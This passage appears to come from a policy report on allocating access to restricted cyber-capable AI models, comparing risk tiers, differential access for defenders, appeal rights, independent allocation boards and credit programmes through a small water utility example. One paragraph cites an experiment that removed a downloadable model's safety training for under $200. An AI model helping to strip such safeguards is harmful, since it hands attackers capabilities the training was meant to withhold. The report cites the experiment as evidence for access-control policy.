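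A small water utility is a hard test for all four. Suppose it belongs to a town of 9,000 people, has six employees and no security staff, and runs its pumps with a supplier's software that it cannot change. Such utilities are at risk. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) described an attack on US water systems that used an apparently AI-generated script, and Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reported that at least 12 states were responding to suspected Iranian cyberattacks.

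Small targets used to benefit from a shortage of skilled attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites research showing that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, and warns that AI could remove much of that bottleneck.

### Tiers set by risk

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may download. In Tier 2, for research and business, users must meet more requirements, such as proof of identity, as the models become more capable. Tier 3 contains the strongest models, which stay on controlled servers for vetted organisations and purposes.

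Each system gets a score from 1 to 3 on four axes: its capability (C), how independently it acts (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and its declared purpose and safety record (S). The highest score sets the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

For example, a coding agent might score 2 on three axes but 3 on independence, because it can work for long periods with authority to act. That puts it in Tier 3. A developer cannot offset the high score by declaring a harmless purpose.

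The paper also proposes a limit on how broadly a developer may offer the system. The rule is X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously). The limit B may not rise as capability, independence or consequences increase, and may not fall as demonstrated safety improves. But the paper gives no formula for B, and its curves are illustrations rather than measurements, so two regulators could both follow the rule while one admitted 50 organisations to a model and the other admitted 50,000.

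Developers could assign the tiers quickly, but nobody would verify their work. Legal thresholds would carry more authority but change slowly. The paper therefore favours having independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers. An international standards organisation would publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. The paper does not estimate what this would cost.

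The main evidence for the three-tier proposal concerns open-weight models. In one experiment it cites, researchers used less than $200 of computing to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model anyone can download. This is a good reason to keep dangerous models on controlled servers, but it does not show that three tiers work better than two or five, or that regulators would assign them well.

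The model also classifies systems rather than applicants. Tier 3 users are expected to have a legitimate need and adequate safeguards, but the model does not rank applicants who qualify. Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether CrowdStrike or a smaller competitor had the better claim to a place in Glasswing.

Under these rules, a regulator might refuse the town's utility even a modest AI tool for controlling its pumps. A system offered for operating critical infrastructure belongs in Tier 3 because of its purpose, even if the underlying model is weak, and the utility has few safeguards despite its obvious need.

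Strict tiers also concentrate power. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, so a literal reading of the tiers would put it in Tier 3 and could take it away from ordinary subscribers. The paper acknowledges that restricting frontier models gives fewer people access to their capabilities, but argues that a broad Tier 2, and Tier 3 access for vetted researchers and auditors, would reduce this concentration. How much this would help depends on how good the Tier 2 models are, and therefore on where regulators draw the line.

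### Giving defenders the advantage

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, which defines differential access as promoting AI among cyber defenders while limiting access to the most dangerous capabilities. The aim is to widen the gap between defenders and attackers, which requires helping defenders as well as restricting attackers.

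Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which gains time but cures nobody. They propose three steps for using that time:

- Triage: decide who needs help first, either by reach (a security company with thousands of customers) or by consequences (a water or power supplier).
- Translation: turn the model into a tool for a particular job, and test it on a simulated plant or hospital before anyone relies on it.
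- Distribution: send engineers to help organisations install and use the tool.

In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that the US government lead in arranging access. A task force would identify the most important systems, and officials would then negotiate access agreements with developers. The agreements would cover cheaper models as well as the strongest, because Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Turning model access into working defensive tools is also expensive. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, one federal programme is investing more than $40 million in automated patching tools for hospitals alone.

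Part of the idea has already been tried. In May 2025 the institute's researchers proposed that a small coalition of AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation test and patch software. All three named organisations became Glasswing partners within a year. This shows that the proposal was practical, but not that it kept defenders ahead of attackers.

The evidence is better for the institute's warning that access alone is not enough. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard showed that by 2 November, open-source maintainers had acknowledged about 71% of the flaws reported to them and patched 12%. Most of the reports had reached someone, so the delay was mainly in fixing the flaws.

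Under differential access, the town's utility would rank low on reach but high on consequences. It would probably never use the model itself. Its security supplier would get a tool built on the model, and an engineer would help install it. Utilities cannot always stop their equipment to apply a patch, so Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also want tools that recommend other protections, such as disconnecting a vulnerable pump controller from the internet.

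The plan could easily arrive too late. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models lag frontier models by about eight months, and a national programme could take longer than that to set up. They treat the short lead as a reason to start at once, and argue that the same institutions would help defenders adapt to later models. The argument is convincing for trained staff and tested tools, which stay useful for years, but those later benefits would do little for a utility attacked soon after open-weight models catch up.

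### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

An applicant could still be refused without explanation under either scheme. Hurel's questions about who sets the tiers, the call to publish the federal framework, and Besanson's proposal for tier transparency each cover part of the remedy. A full due-process rule would place five duties on whoever restricts a model:

- Publish the criteria before anyone applies.
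- Decide by a fixed deadline.
- Give written reasons for a refusal.
- Let someone who did not make the first decision hear an appeal.
- Keep a public register of who has access.

Existing programmes vary widely in how clearly they state who will get access. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns applicants that the form does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access or a timeline. For governments, however, OpenAI approves every verified entity for Daybreak Blue, at half the standard price. Clear rules like this simplify the rest of the process, because a city can tell before it applies whether it will be approved, and would need to appeal only if OpenAI doubted its status as a government entity.

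Appeals need not cost much either. If a developer received 200,000 applications a year, refused 5% of them, and heard appeals from a fifth of the refused applicants, it would have 2,000 appeals to review. At five hours each, these would occupy about six full-time reviewers. Cases in the highest tier would take longer, but there would be far fewer of them.

The developer could disclose its rules and still keep much of the detail secret. For example, it could tell a refused applicant that it was unable to confirm who controls the applicant's company. An honest applicant would then know which documents to send, and the developer would not have revealed which database or intelligence report raised the doubt. If the evidence is classified, a reviewer with a security clearance could examine it and tell the applicant only the result.

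The register could have two versions. The public one would give the number of users, the number of refusals and the average waiting time for each tier, broken down by sector, country and size of organisation. An auditor would see the full list of names.

A developer could make that list easier to verify by adapting a method from Anthropic's ledger of software flaws. On the day it admits a member, the developer could publish a hash of the entry, which the auditor could later use to check that nobody had altered or backdated the entry. The developer would have to add a secret random string to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise anyone could hash the names of likely members and look for a match.

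Due process would give the town's utility a quick and well-explained refusal. An appeal would rightly fail because the utility has nobody to check the model's findings, but the refusal letter could at least direct it to an approved security company. A small testing firm that met every criterion and was still refused would gain much more from due process.

Anthropic already lets refused applicants try again after seven days, so an attacker can learn by trial and error even without an explanation. Developers can still object that explaining a refusal would help a hostile applicant do better next time. This remaining risk is greatest in the top tiers, where the developer could give shorter reasons. An appeal would not let anyone in early, because the applicant would stay out until the reviewer decided.

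### Letting someone else choose

Due process requires a developer to explain its choices, but the developer still decides who gets access. Under independent allocation, that decision would go to a public agency or to a board of developers, security experts and user groups.

Open-source security funding already works somewhat like this. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, not the donors, manage the money. But giving the wrong recipient access to a hacking model could shut down a hospital, a more serious harm than wasted grant money.

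Kidney allocation in the United States has a longer record. A national network, created under a 1984 law, ranks patients for kidneys from deceased donors. The network publishes its ranking rules but keeps patients' records private. A nonprofit ran it for decades under a federal contract, with surgeons, patients and donor families on its board.

In December 2014 the network changed how it counts waiting time, which had usually started when a hospital put a patient on the list. Under the new rule, it could start when the patient began dialysis, which was often earlier. Patients whose doctors had been slow to refer them, who were disproportionately Black, no longer lost that time. The new system was associated with higher transplant rates among Black and Hispanic patients (Melanson et al., 2017).

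The same network had applied the old rule for years, so independence alone had not made the system fair. Public rules and data helped outsiders find the problem. AI access programmes can be similarly unfair if they favour organisations that heard about them first or already knew the developer.

The comparison with kidneys fails in several ways. A kidney can go to only one patient, whereas many organisations can use the same model at once, within the limits of computing capacity. A user can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Most importantly, access to a model can give a user a way to harm strangers, which a transplant does not. An AI board would therefore have to exclude dangerous applicants before ranking the others by need. It would also find success harder to measure, because it could not count prevented attacks as hospitals count surviving patients.

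A board could rank a small town's utility near the bottom because it serves few people, or near the top if the board reserved places for small utilities. Either way, the utility would need someone to operate the model. Otherwise its access could go unused, as have roughly a quarter of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in recent years.

Speed is the main difficulty. The new kidney allocation rules took about a decade to develop, while Anthropic has released a version of Fable about every eleven weeks. Supporters can reply that a board would set priorities in advance rather than for each model. The developer could keep a veto over applicants with poor security, but it would have to justify each use to the board because it could abuse the veto to keep out a competitor.

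### Credits, scans and hands-on help

Developers already pay for several reserved-access programmes, in very different amounts:

| Programme | Offer | Who can apply | Scale or uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | Essential services, local governments, small banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers | OpenAI aims to use it up within six months |
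| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help secure open-source software | A few large pilot grants first |
| Anthropic's programme for state and local governments | Up to $15 million in credits | State, local, tribal and territorial governments | 150 governments if each gets the $100,000 maximum for smaller ones |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Free scans | Established open-source projects | Early version tested on 48 projects |
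| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Safety researchers | Over 100 proposals in one round |

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces already used Daybreak when the subsidy began in September. These include security companies and defence organisations, so the figure does not measure how many small defenders the programme reaches.

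Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, so it probably costs OpenAI less than that in cash. If the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States shared the whole sum equally, each would get $20,000 in credit. That would pay for GPT-6 Cyber to read a billion tokens, but not for anyone to act on what it found. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that many of these organisations need more workers who understand both digital threats and the physical systems they run.

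Anthropic will use the Defender Advantage Fund to support patching known flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. In August, it promised to name the first recipients within weeks. According to StateScoop, Anthropic's credits for governments pay for publicly available models such as Opus 4.8 and products such as Claude Security.

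The OSS Scanner has the most detailed results. Penetration testers checked 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. By contrast, curl rejected more than half of its published reports, but testers and maintainers apply different standards, since a tester can confirm a flaw that a maintainer considers too unlikely to matter.

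Anthropic assesses each application to use the scanner individually. It intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. This protects volunteers from being overwhelmed by unchecked reports, but it leaves out the projects with the fewest people. Projects can pause the reports, and unchecked findings do not start a 90-day countdown to publication.

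Researchers need access to restricted models as well as funding. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners. Reviewers chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A grant can pay a researcher's salary but does not by itself give access to a restricted model. The MAIAM paper proposes requiring access for auditors and attack testers in both of its upper tiers. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, includes a similar proposal from their colleague Theo Bearman, who wants access standards for qualified outside evaluators because the order gives them no apparent role in the government's tests.

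The town's utility qualifies for several of these offers. As a government body it can get Daybreak Blue at half price, and it can apply for credits from both companies. The OSS Scanner is no use to it, because it does not maintain any open-source software. With no security staff, it would benefit more from programmes that send people:

- OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares threat information among state and local governments. It combines model access with guided training and hands-on help.
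- Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program works through suppliers such as Dragos and Rockwell Automation, and sends Anthropic engineers on site, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source*.
- In Texas, a state pilot offers water utilities security assessments and help with repairs, as Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* describes. Microsoft, Google, Palo Alto Networks and ten other companies provide the services.

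Some evidence suggests that this kind of help works. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical assistance. By OpenAI's own account, teams used the support to develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running, but the company does not say how many utilities took part.

Free credits can also be a form of marketing. A utility that builds its defences around one developer's model may have to pay full price when the subsidy ends, as federal agencies might after their $1 contracts. OpenAI argues that defenders have only a short time to close security gaps before attackers get similar tools. That urgency justifies accepting the credits now, but not a permanent tie to one company. A fairer grant would let the utility spend part of the money on staff or another supplier's tools.

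The Texas pilot lasts six months. After that, the utility will still need someone to install updates and respond to alerts, and it could probably afford a specialist only by sharing one with neighbouring towns.
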